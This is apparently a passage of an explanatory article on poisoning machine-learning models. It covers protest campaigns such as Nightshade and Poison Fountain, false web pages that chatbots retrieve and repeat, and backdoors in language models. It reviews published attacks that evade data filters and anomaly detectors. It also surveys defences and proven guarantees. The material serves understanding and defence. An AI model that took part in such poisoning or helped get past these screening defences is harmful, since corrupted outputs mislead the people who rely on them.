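Some people already publish poisoned data as a protest. Nightshade, a tool from the University of Chicago, lets artists slightly alter their pictures before posting them. To a person, a picture of a dog still looks like a dog, but a model that trains on enough altered pictures starts to connect the word "dog" with something else, such as a cat. This is clean-label poisoning, since the caption remains correct. The tool's developers want to make training on art without permission more expensive, so that companies have a reason to pay for licences. Nightshade targets image generators and has no effect on models that learn only from text.

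Poison Fountain started in January 2026. Its organisers want website owners to give crawlers material that looks normal but contains mistakes, such as computer code with logical errors. According to Futurism, an anonymous source told The Register that the project's members work for major US AI companies. 24sata reports that the organisers cite the warnings of the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton. They argue that regulation is too slow and AI is already too widely available, so they have chosen to attack the data it depends on.

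Neither Futurism nor 24sata reports any measured effect on a production model. The 250-document study is also a poor guide to what the project could achieve. Faulty code has no rare trigger to separate it from other training data, so it has to compete with a huge amount of working code for the same tasks. The web was already full of buggy code before anyone added more deliberately, and models still learned to program from it. Repeating one particular mistake many times, in code for a programming tool that few people write about, would be more likely to damage a model.

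By August 2026 a wider movement had formed. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* says the movement aims to make these chatbots useless and warns of "a huge risk of collateral damage". AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports that one group on Reddit had 46,000 followers after seven months. Its members write false stories as first-person accounts because AI companies value that kind of text.

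The main objection is that the harm would extend beyond the companies to everyone who relies on search, summaries and automated tools, as 24sata points out. A programmer who copies faulty code from a chatbot may never have heard of the protest, and the program's users may not have either. The companies may even suffer less than others, since they can pay for better filters than a university or small developer can.

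Wilkowski (2026), in *AI poisoning*, accepts that people can often manipulate AI systems, but doubts that doing so counts as resistance to the exploitation of creative work or to the flood of machine-made text online. A campaign that publishes thousands of pages of false text adds to that flood. Nightshade is easier to defend on this point because it changes only the artist's own pictures, which people can still enjoy.

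### False pages that chatbots look up

Many of the best-known successes of AI poisoning probably never changed a model's weights. For example, a journalist spent 20 minutes writing an entirely invented web page about the best hot-dog eaters among technology reporters, with himself in first place. Less than 24 hours later, leading chatbots were repeating it. They had almost certainly searched the web, found the page and put its text into their context, since a day is far too short for a company to collect a page, train a new model on it and release the result. Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* nevertheless presents this as a case of poisoned training data.

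AdNews describes the Reddit group's most striking result, in which DuckDuckGo's AI search summary once included the claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Wilkowski's example is a cat called Sir Mewlington Von Pissbreath, which wore a top hat and spoke Cantonese according to Google's AI Overviews. The same explanation fits both cases, because both products summarize search results.

This kind of attack is much easier than poisoning the weights. The page only has to appear in one search, and on an obscure subject there may be no competing pages, as with the hot-dog eaters. The attack is also easier to undo, because the chatbot no longer sees the page once the search engine drops it.

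The Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin claims in many languages, may be trying to influence both the data that language models are trained on and the pages that chatbots retrieve. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in March 2025 that leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims and sometimes cited its articles. A citation shows that a chatbot retrieved the article, but not that training on the network's pages had changed the model. A claim repeated without a citation could have come from either training or retrieval.

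To tell whether a model learned a false claim in training or found it through web search, a tester can turn off search and memory and ask the same question in a new conversation. If the claim disappears, it probably came from a retrieved page. If it remains, the tester can ask an earlier version of the model, trained before the false pages appeared. If only the newer version makes the claim, over many attempts and with search turned off, that would be good evidence that the false pages had affected its weights.

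## Screening data, testing updates and rolling back

Before training, developers can refuse or remove bad data. During training, they can limit how far it moves the weights. After training, they can test the new model and restore the old one if the new one is worse. Each defence misses some attacks, so developers usually need several.

### Records of where data came from

Good records protect data from tampering after a developer has collected it. *AI Data Security* (2025), a guide by the US National Security Agency and five partner agencies from the US, Australia, New Zealand and the UK, recommends a cryptographically signed log that people can add to but not alter. Anyone who revises a dataset signs the new version. Software checks the database's certificate at each training run, and if the check fails, the developer stops the run and audits the data. If a model later proves faulty, the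 log helps the developer trace the data responsible to its supplier, though a signature does not show that the data was true.

Some large image collections are lists of web addresses, and each developer has to download the images separately. If a website's registration expires, a new owner can replace the images at those addresses. The NSA estimates that someone could often control enough of such a collection to poison it for about $1,000, and in one case for $60. To prevent this, the publisher of the list records a hash of every image, which is a short code calculated from the file's contents, and the developer discards any download that doesn't match. This works well against changes made after the hashes were recorded, but it also discards images that their owners changed for legitimate reasons.

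Wikipedia has a different weakness, because it publishes copies of its text twice a month at known times. A copy can include a false edit that volunteers would have corrected a few hours later. The guide suggests copying the pages in random order, or holding back new edits until someone has reviewed them, but neither helps if no one notices the false edit.

Pages from the open web usually have no trusted publisher and no original version to compare them with. The guide suggests checking whether sources agree, for example by accepting an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites. That would stop an attacker with one website, but not necessarily a network of sites such as Pravda's. It would also exclude much accurate information about obscure subjects, which may appear in only one place.

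### Limits on sources and duplicates

A developer can also limit how much data it accepts from one source. If it collects 1,000 labels on a subject and takes at most ten from each account, one account controls at most 1% of them, and an attacker needs at least 51 accounts for a majority. The limit's effectiveness therefore depends on how well the developer screens new accounts for fake ones, which security researchers call sybils.

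The limit should apply to each subject separately, because an attacker who supplies a tiny share of all the data can still supply most of the data on one obscure subject, as in the experiment on chatbot votes.

If a network learns tasks in sequence, such a limit would stop one supplier from providing all the data for a task. The developer would have to combine data from several suppliers or mix the new data with old examples it trusts. Training would then be closer to joint training, where the attacks of Pawlak and colleagues damaged only the poisoned classes. But the developer may have to wait for a second supplier.

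Deduplication also limits what an attacker gains by submitting many versions of one file. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the NIST taxonomy of attacks (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), describes an incident at VirusTotal, a service that analyses suspicious files. Someone submitted similar but not identical samples from one ransomware family, which led to that ransomware being misclassified. A search for near-duplicates might have grouped those samples.

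### Removing outliers

Outlier removal deletes training examples that look unlike the rest. It catches crude poison, such as emails containing tens of thousands of words. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) tested five such filters on simple classifiers. Two measured how far an example was from the average for its class. The other three measured its distance from its nearest neighbours, how badly a trained model fitted it, and how far it departed from the main patterns in the data.

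The filters stopped every older attack the researchers tried, so they designed new attacks to get past them. Adding poisoned examples equal to 3% of the clean data raised the error rate from 3% to 24% on emails and from 12% to 29% on film reviews. The filters judged each example by how unusual it looked, but the attacker could choose the poisoned examples together so that each one looked normal. These were worst-case tests, because the attacker knew the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure. Even so, a filter that has stopped only older attacks may fail against an attacker who knows about it.

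Filters also delete legitimate data. *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* (2022) points out that outlier detection can flag harmless examples. For example, the most unusual scan in a medical dataset may be the only one that shows a rare disease.

Most filters assume that bad data is rare, so they can miss bad examples or delete clean ones when most or all of a task's data is poisoned. Suppose clean photographs have a sharpness of 10 and blurred ones a sharpness of 2. If 3 of 100 photographs are blurred, the average is 9.76, and a filter that removes the three furthest from the average removes the blurred ones. If 97 are blurred, the average is 2.24 and the filter removes the three clean photographs. If all 100 are blurred, they are all equally close to the average, so the filter can't tell that any are bad.

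The developer could compare such a task with earlier ones, but it may have deleted the earlier data, and a new task should look different anyway. Very rare poison is also hard to find. According to Vassilev and colleagues, filters for backdoors work better when poison makes up a relatively large share of the data than when it is stealthy. So filters work best when there is enough poison to form a pattern but still enough clean data to show what is normal.

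### Clipping, trimming and medians

Defences during training are meant to limit the effect of bad examples that get through screening. Suppose ten examples each produce a gradient for the same weight, and nine of the gradients are +1 and one is −100. Their mean is −9.1, so the one bad example has reversed the direction of the training step and made it about nine times as large.

Clipping shrinks any gradient above a chosen size to that size. With a limit of 1, the −100 becomes −1 and the mean is 0.8, so the step goes in the right direction but is slightly too small. Trimming removes the highest and lowest values before taking the mean, which gives 1. The median, the middle value, is also 1. The table shows how these methods deal with other sets of ten gradients, where trimming removes one value from each end.

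| Gradients | Mean | Clipped mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine at +1, one at −100 | −9.1 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| Six at +1, four at −100 | −39.4 | 0.2 | −36.9 | 1 |
| Four at +1, six at −1 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.25 | −1 |
| Nine at 0, one at −100 | −10 | −0.1 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, trimming fails because it removes only one of the four bad values, but clipping and the median still give the right direction. In the third row, most of the examples are bad. Clipping changes nothing because no gradient is unusually large, and the median does more harm than the plain mean because it completely ignores the clean examples. When an attacker supplies a whole task, every gradient comes from the attacker's data, so there is no clean value to select.

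The last row could describe a weight that responds only to a rare trigger. Clipping makes the poisoned step 100 times smaller, but 100 such steps have the same effect as one unclipped step, because no clean example moves the weight back. The median blocks the change, but it would also block a true fact that appeared in only one of the ten examples. Almost every fact in a language model's training data is rare in this sense, so using the median gradient of each batch would prevent the model from learning most of those facts.

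These methods are more practical for combining the devices' updates in federated learning. Vassilev and colleagues report that a determined attacker can still design updates that pass the rules for excluding suspicious ones. They add that clipping gives partial protection but usually lowers accuracy.

Trimming can also remove whole examples, so that a model is fitted only to those it predicts with the smallest errors. *Manipulating Machine Learning* (2018) reports that one such method, TRIM, was the only defence tested that consistently worked against the strongest attack on models that predict numbers. Three other methods sometimes gave worse results than no defence. When a model must keep learning, trimming by error can also discard the first accurate reports of an unexpected event, because they too produce large errors.

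### Testing each example's effect

Nelson and colleagues, who showed how to flood the SpamBayes filter, also proposed a defence called reject on negative impact (RONI). (The NIST taxonomy mistakenly expands the abbreviation as "Region of Non-Interest".) The software trains one spam filter without a suspicious email and another with it, then tests both on mail that is already correctly labelled. If the email makes the filter much worse, the developer leaves it out of the real training data.

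They report that the defence greatly reduced the harm from flooding, but their trials used only 20 training emails and 50 test emails. One email has a visible effect in a set that small, though it might not among 10,000. Training separate models to judge every example would be far too expensive for a large language model, but a developer could test whole batches or all the data from one supplier.

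RONI can only detect harm that shows up in its test. A contractor who poisons a spam filter to block one competitor's bid does little damage to the filtering of other mail, and the test set probably contains nothing like the bid. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (2018) reports that RONI generally works against indiscriminate poisoning but missed most of the targeted examples that had little effect on overall performance. A version that also tested the attacker's target caught more of them, but *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) explains that the defender would have to know the target in advance.

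The test data can also make RONI reject honest contributors. *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (2018) describes a trial with handwritten digits in which the test set contained equal numbers of all ten digits, but participants' data was much less varied. RONI gave negative scores to all but one participant, an honest one who had images of the digit 1. Training on a single digit makes a model worse at recognising the others, even if every label is correct.

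### Trusted tests and staged release

A developer also needs to test the complete updated model on examples from a source the attacker cannot influence, rather than on examples held back from the new data. The test should cover old tasks as well as new ones, since attacks such as BrainWash mainly reduce performance on tasks the network was trained on earlier.

A single overall score can hide serious damage. Suppose a test has 20 questions on each of 50 subjects. If the number of correct answers on one subject falls from 18 to 9, the overall score drops by only 0.9 percentage points. A developer who checks each subject separately will notice the loss. But 20 questions are too few to measure small changes in a subject, so a test that measures them across many subjects must be large.

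Tests of this kind can catch indiscriminate poisoning and most cases of severe forgetting, but usually not backdoors. Some specialised methods try to reconstruct a backdoor's trigger or examine the network for signs of tampering. Vassilev and colleagues warn that these methods generally assume a fixed trigger pattern, and that one of them requires the defender to train thousands of additional models.

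Ordinary tests would also miss the preparation for Pang and colleagues' delayed attack. A developer might detect it by training a copy of the model on one more batch of trusted data and retesting the copy, since even a clean batch made the prepared network worse.

Releasing an update to a few users first limits the harm and may reveal faults that the tests missed. But a fault that affects one request in 100,000 has only about a 10% chance of occurring in 10,000 trial requests, and it takes about 300,000 requests to raise that chance to 95%. An attacker who has planted a backdoor can also wait until the full release to use it.

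### Checkpoints and rollback

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights, and rollback means restoring one. Storing checkpoints costs little compared with training. A model with 7 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes 14 gigabytes, so a year of weekly copies needs about 730 gigabytes.

The developer has to keep copies of the model for longer than an attack might go unnoticed. If poison enters a weekly update in week 10 and the developer discovers it after the update in week 16, the last clean copy is from week 9. Restoring that copy also removes what the model learned from clean data over those seven weeks. If the developer has good records, it can retrain the model on the data from those weeks, leaving out what the supplier of the poison contributed. Vassilev and colleagues also describe poison forensics, a technique that traces a known attack back to the training examples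 responsible.

Restoring earlier weights doesn't remove false examples from a replay store or a log of user feedback. Unless the developer deletes them, the next update will train the model on them again.

### A detector for poisoned tasks

Pawlak and colleagues combined checkpoints with an automatic test for tasks in which all or most of the data is poisoned. The software saves the network before each task and trains it on the new data. It then runs the task's images through the old and new versions and averages each layer's activity over the images. The distance between a layer's two averages measures how much training changed its response.

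Next, the software keeps a running total of these distances from the first layer to the last. The score is the angle of a line from the first total to the final one. Suppose a clean task changes three layers by 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The running totals are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, a rise of 0.35 per layer, which gives an angle of about 19 degrees. A poisoned task that changes the layers by 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 gives totals of 0.3, 0.9 and 1.8, a rise of 0.75 per layer and an angle of about 37 degrees. The score therefore depends on the average change across the layers after the first.

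To set a threshold, the developer trains several times on an early task that it believes is clean, using different random settings each time. The threshold might be the largest angle from these runs, or a slightly lower one to catch more attacks. If a later task's angle exceeds the threshold, the software restores the saved weights and skips the task.

The table shows results for CIFAR-100 tasks with ten classes each. The interquartile range is the spread of the middle half of the clean angles.

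| Threshold | Caught when all classes are blurred | Caught when half the classes are blurred | False alarms on clean tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest clean angle | 80% | 60% | 2% |
| 90th percentile of clean angles | 85% | 70% | 2% |
| Largest angle minus interquartile range | 95% | 70% | 9% |
| 75th percentile of clean angles | 95% | 80% | 20% |

The detector needs no old data and still caught most of the attacks. It was less effective against the half-blurred tasks, which can damage both earlier and later learning.

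The false-alarm rate is also very uncertain. Pawlak and colleagues describe a test set with 8% poisoned tasks, but their percentages fit 45 clean tasks and 20 poisoned ones. A rate of 2% would then mean one false alarm in 45 clean tasks, and the true rate could plausibly be as high as 12%. They also chose the 90th percentile as the best threshold after comparing several on these same tasks, so it may do somewhat worse on new ones.

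When attacks are rare, most alarms can be false even if the false-alarm rate is low. Suppose 10 of 1,000 tasks are half-blurred and the developer uses the 90th percentile. The detector would catch seven of the blurred tasks and wrongly flag about 22 of the 990 clean ones, so about three quarters of its alarms would be false. Since the software skips every flagged task, someone should examine each one before the developer discards it for good.

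The method also depends on using a clean task to set the threshold, because a poisoned one may make the threshold too high to catch later attacks. Pawlak and colleagues found that poisoning the first task did the most lasting damage, though they point out that developers have more control over the first task than over later ones. They measured how well the detector identifies poisoned tasks, but not how accurate a network is after skipping all the flagged ones.

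### The costs of caution

Any defence that rejects unusual data will sometimes reject legitimate new data. A spam filter must adapt when a company starts sending a new kind of invoice, and a network trained on daytime photographs should change a lot when it first learns from night-time ones. If the developer blocks these updates, the model may become less accurate even though nobody has attacked it.

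The speed of a change does not reliably show its cause. NSA advises that gradual changes are more likely to be natural drift and abrupt ones are more likely to be an attack. But Kloft and Laskov, and Rubinstein and colleagues, described attacks on anomaly detectors that worked through small steps that each looked normal. Legitimate changes can also be abrupt. NSA's own examples of drift include a data feed that switches from miles to kilometres and a company merger that changes who uses which files. An operator therefore needs to find out where the new data came from and what it changed.

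Checks also slow updates. Cursor can release a new version of its Tab model about every two hours. If each version had to pass a full day of tests before the next round of learning could start, the company would make one update a day instead of about twelve. That delay might be acceptable for a tool that suggests code, but could be dangerous for an intrusion detector that has to respond to a new attack.

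Some poisoned data will pass every test, because the developer can only test for harm it has thought of, whereas an attacker can choose a single input, an obscure subject or a trigger that no one else uses. Trusted data is the best protection, but it is expensive to collect and soon goes out of date in a fast-changing field. When these defences fail, the developer has to rely on limiting the damage and recovering quickly.

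### Official guidance

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) released the joint guide on May 22, 2025. According to *CISA's New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), the guide's intended readers include defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. Much of its advice is ordinary computer security, such as encrypting data and restricting who can change it.

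For systems that keep learning, the guide's most important instruction is to retest the model whenever it takes in new data or user feedback, and to protect that feedback as carefully as the original training data. The guide also recommends screening the data before every training run that adjusts the model's parameters. It advises organisations that buy data or models to strongly consider asking suppliers to certify that the data or models contain no known compromised data. Organisations without the resources to check web-crawled data should not use it for now, according to the guide. It says that nobody can yet prescribe precise filtering methods for builders of large models, and it lets operators decide how often to run checks.

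The NIST taxonomy, published two months earlier, is also voluntary. Vassilev and colleagues recommend combining data screening with access controls, records of where data came from, and training methods that resist poisoning. For generative models, they recommend checking the hashes of data downloaded from the web, but warn that finding poisoned data in a very large collection may be extremely difficult.

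An article in the trade publication ExecutiveGov promoting a defence conference in February 2027 refers readers to the 2025 joint guide. It also cites the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which calls for secure and resilient AI in national security and for agencies to share information about threats.

Vassilev and colleagues also advise developers to treat a model as an untrusted part of a larger system, so that a bad output can do only limited harm. For example, a company using a coding assistant could require a person or a separate program to check the assistant's code before anyone runs it. This reduces the harm even when poisoned data has passed every earlier check, whether the model's weights are frozen or still changing.

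## What has been proved about learning from poisoned data

A mathematical proof can show that a defence stops every attack of a given kind, including attacks nobody has invented yet, whereas an experiment can show only that it stops the attacks someone has tried. But a proof applies only if the learner and the attacker meet its assumptions, and the assumptions in existing proofs differ greatly from how companies train large language models.

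### When false data is in the majority

Suppose a developer collects 1,000 temperature readings from one place. Half cluster around 10 °C and half around 20 °C, and an attacker has faked one of the groups. If the fake readings vary in the same way as real ones, no calculation on the readings can show which group is real. If the attacker supplies 600 of the readings, a method that selects the larger group will select the wrong one. As with wrong labels, the false readings do this much damage only if they agree with each other. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) uses this kind of symmetry to explain why a learner cannot in general recover the right answer once half of its data is false.

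Charikar and colleagues study two ways around the limit. The learner can return a short list of answers, at least one of which is accurate, or it can use a small set of trusted data to choose among them. In the temperature example, the list would be 10 and 20, and one reading of 10.4 from a reliable thermometer would be enough to choose 10. An attacker who controls 90% of the data could build nine false clusters as large as the real one, so the list would need ten answers. The number of trusted examples needed to choose from a list grows only with the logarithm of its length.

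They prove that short lists are possible for several problems even when most of the data is false. False data can't move the answer far if it resembles the real data, and it forms its own cluster if it looks very different. The answers get less precise as the share of real data shrinks. When it falls from 25% to 1%, their bound on the error of an estimated average grows roughly fivefold.

*Semi-verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (2021) extends the idea to data labelled by crowd workers and proves that a learner can still find a simple cut-off rule when most workers are adversarial. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) notes that even the best answer on the lists produced by earlier methods was rough, and examines when a more accurate list is possible.

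The developer of a language model would need trusted data on every subject where false text might outnumber true text, and the attacker can choose the subject. A thousand verified medical facts would not help the developer decide which of two stories about an obscure company is true.

### Which attacks on continual learning have a defence

In *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Hu and Duan (2026) ask when a network that learns tasks in sequence can withstand poisoning. Their learner penalises changes to its weights, as EWC does. The attacker knows the current model and the task's data. They count an attack as defensible if the learner's error provably shrinks towards zero as the number of tasks grows.

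They classify attacks by three properties. A frequent attack poisons a fixed share of the tasks, while an infrequent one poisons only a fixed number, however long the sequence gets. An attack's strength is how much it can change each task's data, and they call it unbounded if it grows at least in proportion to the number of tasks. Finally, the poison may shift the average of the data, for example by adding 2 to every label, or it may be noise that averages to zero.

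| Tasks poisoned | Strength per task | Average shifted? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed share | Bounded | Yes | No guarantee |
| Fixed share | Unbounded | Yes or no | No guarantee |
| Fixed number | Unbounded | Yes or no | Error shrinks to zero |
| Fixed share | Bounded | No | Error shrinks to zero |

The impossibility proof uses a model with only one weight. Suppose the weight's correct value is 10. Each task supplies a noisy estimate of that value, the attacker adds 2 to every estimate, and the learner moves the weight part of the way towards each result. If the learner keeps responding to new data, the weight settles at 12. If the penalty is strong enough to prevent that, it also keeps the weight too close to its starting value when the data is clean. The learner can't avoid both failures, because the poisoned data is exactly what it would receive if the correct value were 12.

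Noise with no shift is easier to handle, because averaging over many tasks removes most of it. With 100 tasks and a noise variance of 100, the average has a variance of 1. But if the attacker raises the noise variance to 1,000 when there are 1,000 tasks, the average still has a variance of 1, so the extra tasks don't help.

According to the paper's abstract, no defence succeeds when an attacker poisons a linear proportion of tasks with shifts or unbounded noise. The proof covers only the case where the attacker poisons every task and the learner has no clean data. It does not establish what happens if the attacker reaches only one task in ten. A permanent error can also be small. If one task in ten carried the shift of 2, a plain average over the tasks would settle at 10.2, which many operators could accept.

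### Task-to-task verification

When an attacker can poison only a few tasks, the learner can try to find and discard them. A large change in the weights may mean that the latest task is poisoned, but it may also mean that a clean task is correcting the damage from an earlier poisoned one.

Hu and Duan resolve part of this ambiguity by combining the last two weight changes so that the effect of everything before them cancels out. Suppose the correct weight is 10 and each task moves the weight halfway to the value that its data indicates. In this case their detection score is:

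score = size of (2 × latest change − previous change)

The table follows the weight through one poisoned task if nobody removes the damage.

| Task | Value indicated by the data | Weight after training | Change | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Poisoned | 30 | 20 | +10 | 20 |
| Clean | 10 | 15 | −5 | 20 |
| Clean | 10 | 12.5 | −2.5 | 0 |

The score here is the difference between the values that two neighbouring tasks indicate. The last clean task still changes the weight by 2.5, but its score is zero because it indicates the same value as the task before it. With many weights, tables of curvatures and penalties replace the numbers 2 and 1.

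The software flags any score well above the recent average. A high score doesn't identify which of the two tasks is poisoned, so the software discards both updates and restores the weights from before them. The developer may therefore lose a clean task along with the poisoned one.

With this defence, Hu and Duan prove that the final error is at most proportional to:

(number of poisoned tasks)² ÷ (ε × total number of tasks)

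The error is the average squared distance between the final weights and the correct ones, and ε is the accepted chance of at least one false alarm over the whole sequence. Raising the number of poisoned tasks from two to six makes the bound nine times as large, and bringing it back down takes nine times as many tasks.

The square appears because attacks too small to trigger an alarm may all push the weights in the same direction. Six such attacks can move the weights six times as far as one, which makes the squared distance 36 times as large. In a longer sequence, each task has less influence on the final weights, but there are also more chances for a false alarm, so the alarm threshold has to be higher, which lets slightly larger attacks through. The first effect is stronger, so the bound falls in proportion to the length of the sequence.

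The guarantee applies to linear regression, in which the output is a weighted sum of the inputs. The attacker may change only the labels, and the tasks together must contain enough information about every weight. The same weights must be correct for every task, which removes much of the difficulty of continual learning, since no task brings a real change that the detector could mistake for poison. The proof appears to cover only attacks that would escape detection whatever the next task contained. A larger attack might escape because the next task happened to contain little information about the weights the attack had changed.

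An attacker could keep every score low by moving the indicated value from 10 to 11, then to 12, and so on, like the gradual attacks on anomaly detectors. A long attack of this kind requires many poisoned tasks, which the guarantee excludes.

### Frequent noise

If nearly every task contains some poison, discarding suspicious tasks would leave almost nothing to learn from. For frequent, bounded noise with no shift, Hu and Duan instead adjust the penalty on weight changes. The attacker does the most damage by concentrating its noise where a small change in the labels moves the weights furthest. The defence strengthens the penalty in the most exposed directions until the attacker gains equally from each of them. It works without identifying the poisoned tasks because it is designed for the worst case in every task.

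EWC's error also shrinks to zero under this kind of attack, and both methods have an error bound inversely proportional to the number of tasks. The new defence has a smaller multiplier in that bound. With EWC, one direction that the data contains little information about can dominate the error, whereas the new penalty spreads the damage over several directions. The proof of this improvement covers only the case where the exposed directions stay the same over time.

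### Tests on image classifiers

Hu and Duan tested task-to-task verification on the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 photographs, splitting each collection into 100 tasks of 500 images. For CIFAR-100 they used a frozen, pre-trained image network and trained only a final linear layer. For CIFAR-10 they trained a small network from scratch. The attacker poisoned 10 of the 100 tasks.

The software raised an alarm when a score exceeded 2.5 times the average of the previous five, and it caught every attack on both datasets. On CIFAR-100, accuracy after discarding the flagged tasks stayed close to its level without an attack. Accuracy there remained fairly stable even with no defence, so the attack did limited harm and accuracy alone would not have revealed it. The network trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 was less stable.

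These tests were easier than real use in two ways. On CIFAR-100, the attacker added 10 to each of the 768 numbers describing an image, a crude change that a simple filter might also have caught. Since each task was a random sample from the same collection, the detector never had to distinguish poisoned data from a genuine change of subject. The guarantee also doesn't strictly cover these attacks, because they altered the inputs and not the labels.

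Hu and Duan also compared EWC with a version of iCaRL that stored five images per class for CIFAR-100 and ten for CIFAR-10. When only ten tasks were poisoned, iCaRL did better than EWC because its stored clean images kept the network from drifting fully towards the poison. When the attacker could add noise to every CIFAR-100 task, iCaRL did much worse than EWC. Hu and Duan attribute this to their version of iCaRL not penalizing weight changes. Its store had probably also filled up with poisoned images. These results are only experimental, since Hu and Duan have no theory for replay.

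### Guarantees by voting

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) provides a guarantee for each individual answer. The method divides the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each part, and takes a vote. A fixed rule assigns each example to a part based only on the example's contents, so adding or removing one example can change at most one model's vote.

Suppose 40 of 50 models classify an image as a cat and 10 classify it as a dog. If 14 models switch from cat to dog, cat still wins 26 to 24, so adding or removing 14 examples cannot change the answer, whatever they contain. A fifteenth could produce a tie. Altering an existing example counts as removing one and adding another, and may affect two models, so the same vote protects against only seven altered examples.

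The table shows how many additions or removals the method provably tolerated for at least half of the test images.

| Images | Models | Accuracy without poison | Examples tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| German traffic signs | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
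| German traffic signs | 100 | 55.9% | 4 |

Using more models raises the highest possible guarantee but leaves each model with less data. Using many models worked for digits, where each of 3,000 models learned from about 20 images. With photographs and traffic signs, the models became so inaccurate that they agreed less often and the guarantee shrank.

If the attacker can change the labels but not the images, all the models can share features learned from the images without their labels. With 1,000 models, this version kept 89.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and tolerated 392 wrong labels.

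Voting also protects against backdoors that rely on poisoned training data, according to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023). *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes a limit on how much poison any learner can withstand. If the conjecture is right, voting comes within a constant factor of that limit when the individual models learn from as little data as possible, so a much better method may not exist.

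Voting is too expensive for large language models. To rule out an attack with 250 documents, the number Souly and colleagues used for their backdoor, a developer would need at least 500 models that all agreed, each trained on a five-hundredth of the text. Language models also write open-ended answers, which are harder to count as votes than a choice between cat and dog. Voting among small modules added to one shared language model would be affordable, but it would not protect against poison in the shared model's training data.

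### Guarantees based on when data arrived

A limit on the number of poisoned examples is of little use if an attacker can post as many as they like. In *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, Wang and Feizi (2023) instead limit the attacker's time, measuring how long before the end of data collection an attack began (its earliness) and how long it lasted.

In the simplest version of their defence, the developer trains a new model each month on that month's data alone, and the latest 24 models vote. If all 24 agree on an answer, an attacker who began within the last 11 months can change at most 11 votes, even by supplying every example in that period, and the 13 older models still form a majority. An attack that lasted 11 months and then stopped would also fail. If each model trains on three months of data instead, a single poisoned month affects three models, so the vote can withstand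 an attack of at most nine months.

Wang and Feizi tested the method on the task of sorting 191,939 HuffPost headlines from 2012 to 2017 into 41 categories. They added a simple classifier for each month to a frozen language model. With 24 monthly classifiers, the answers for a sizable share of headlines were provably safe from attacks that began no more than 8 to 11 months earlier, or that lasted no more than 6 to 9 months. Accuracy was low to begin with, at about 54% for a classifier trained on the latest month.

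The guarantee assumes that the attacker can't falsify the dates. A website's owner can print any date on a page, so a developer who collects web pages could instead use the date its own crawler first saw each one. The attacker can also wait, keeping the poison in place for 13 months.

Legitimate changes face the same delay. If the right answer to a question changes, 13 new monthly models have to learn it before they outvote the old ones, and news can change much faster than that. For world news, a single classifier trained on the latest month was right 59.0% of the time, compared with 25.6% for one trained on the latest 12 months together. For travel headlines, training on 12 months instead of one raised accuracy from 52.3% to 62.3%.

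The developer trains only one new model a month. The 24 small classifiers in this test shared most of their computation, but running 24 complete language models for every request would take far more computation. As with other voting methods, when the classifiers share one pre-trained model, the guarantee depends on that model being clean.

### Attackers who adapt

An attacker who can watch a model learn can choose each poisoned example in response to the last update. In *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) calculate the most harm such an attacker can do. They assume that each new example comes from the attacker with a fixed probability and that its value must lie within an allowed range, which an outlier filter might enforce. The attacker may otherwise know everything about the learner and follow any strategy.

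A developer can use the calculation to choose a model's settings before release. Pulling the estimates towards zero or adding random noise to the updates can limit the attacker's influence, but both make the model less accurate on clean data. The developer picks the settings that best balance ordinary accuracy against the worst case, averaged over the kinds of data they expect.

The bound covers the model's average loss over an unlimited run, and a brief collapse like the one Pang and colleagues produced with a single batch might barely change that average. Bose and colleagues mention language models trained on feedback from untrusted users as a reason for their work. Their method applies in principle to any learning rule, but so far they can compute the bound in practice only for estimating a mean and for linear classifiers with two classes.
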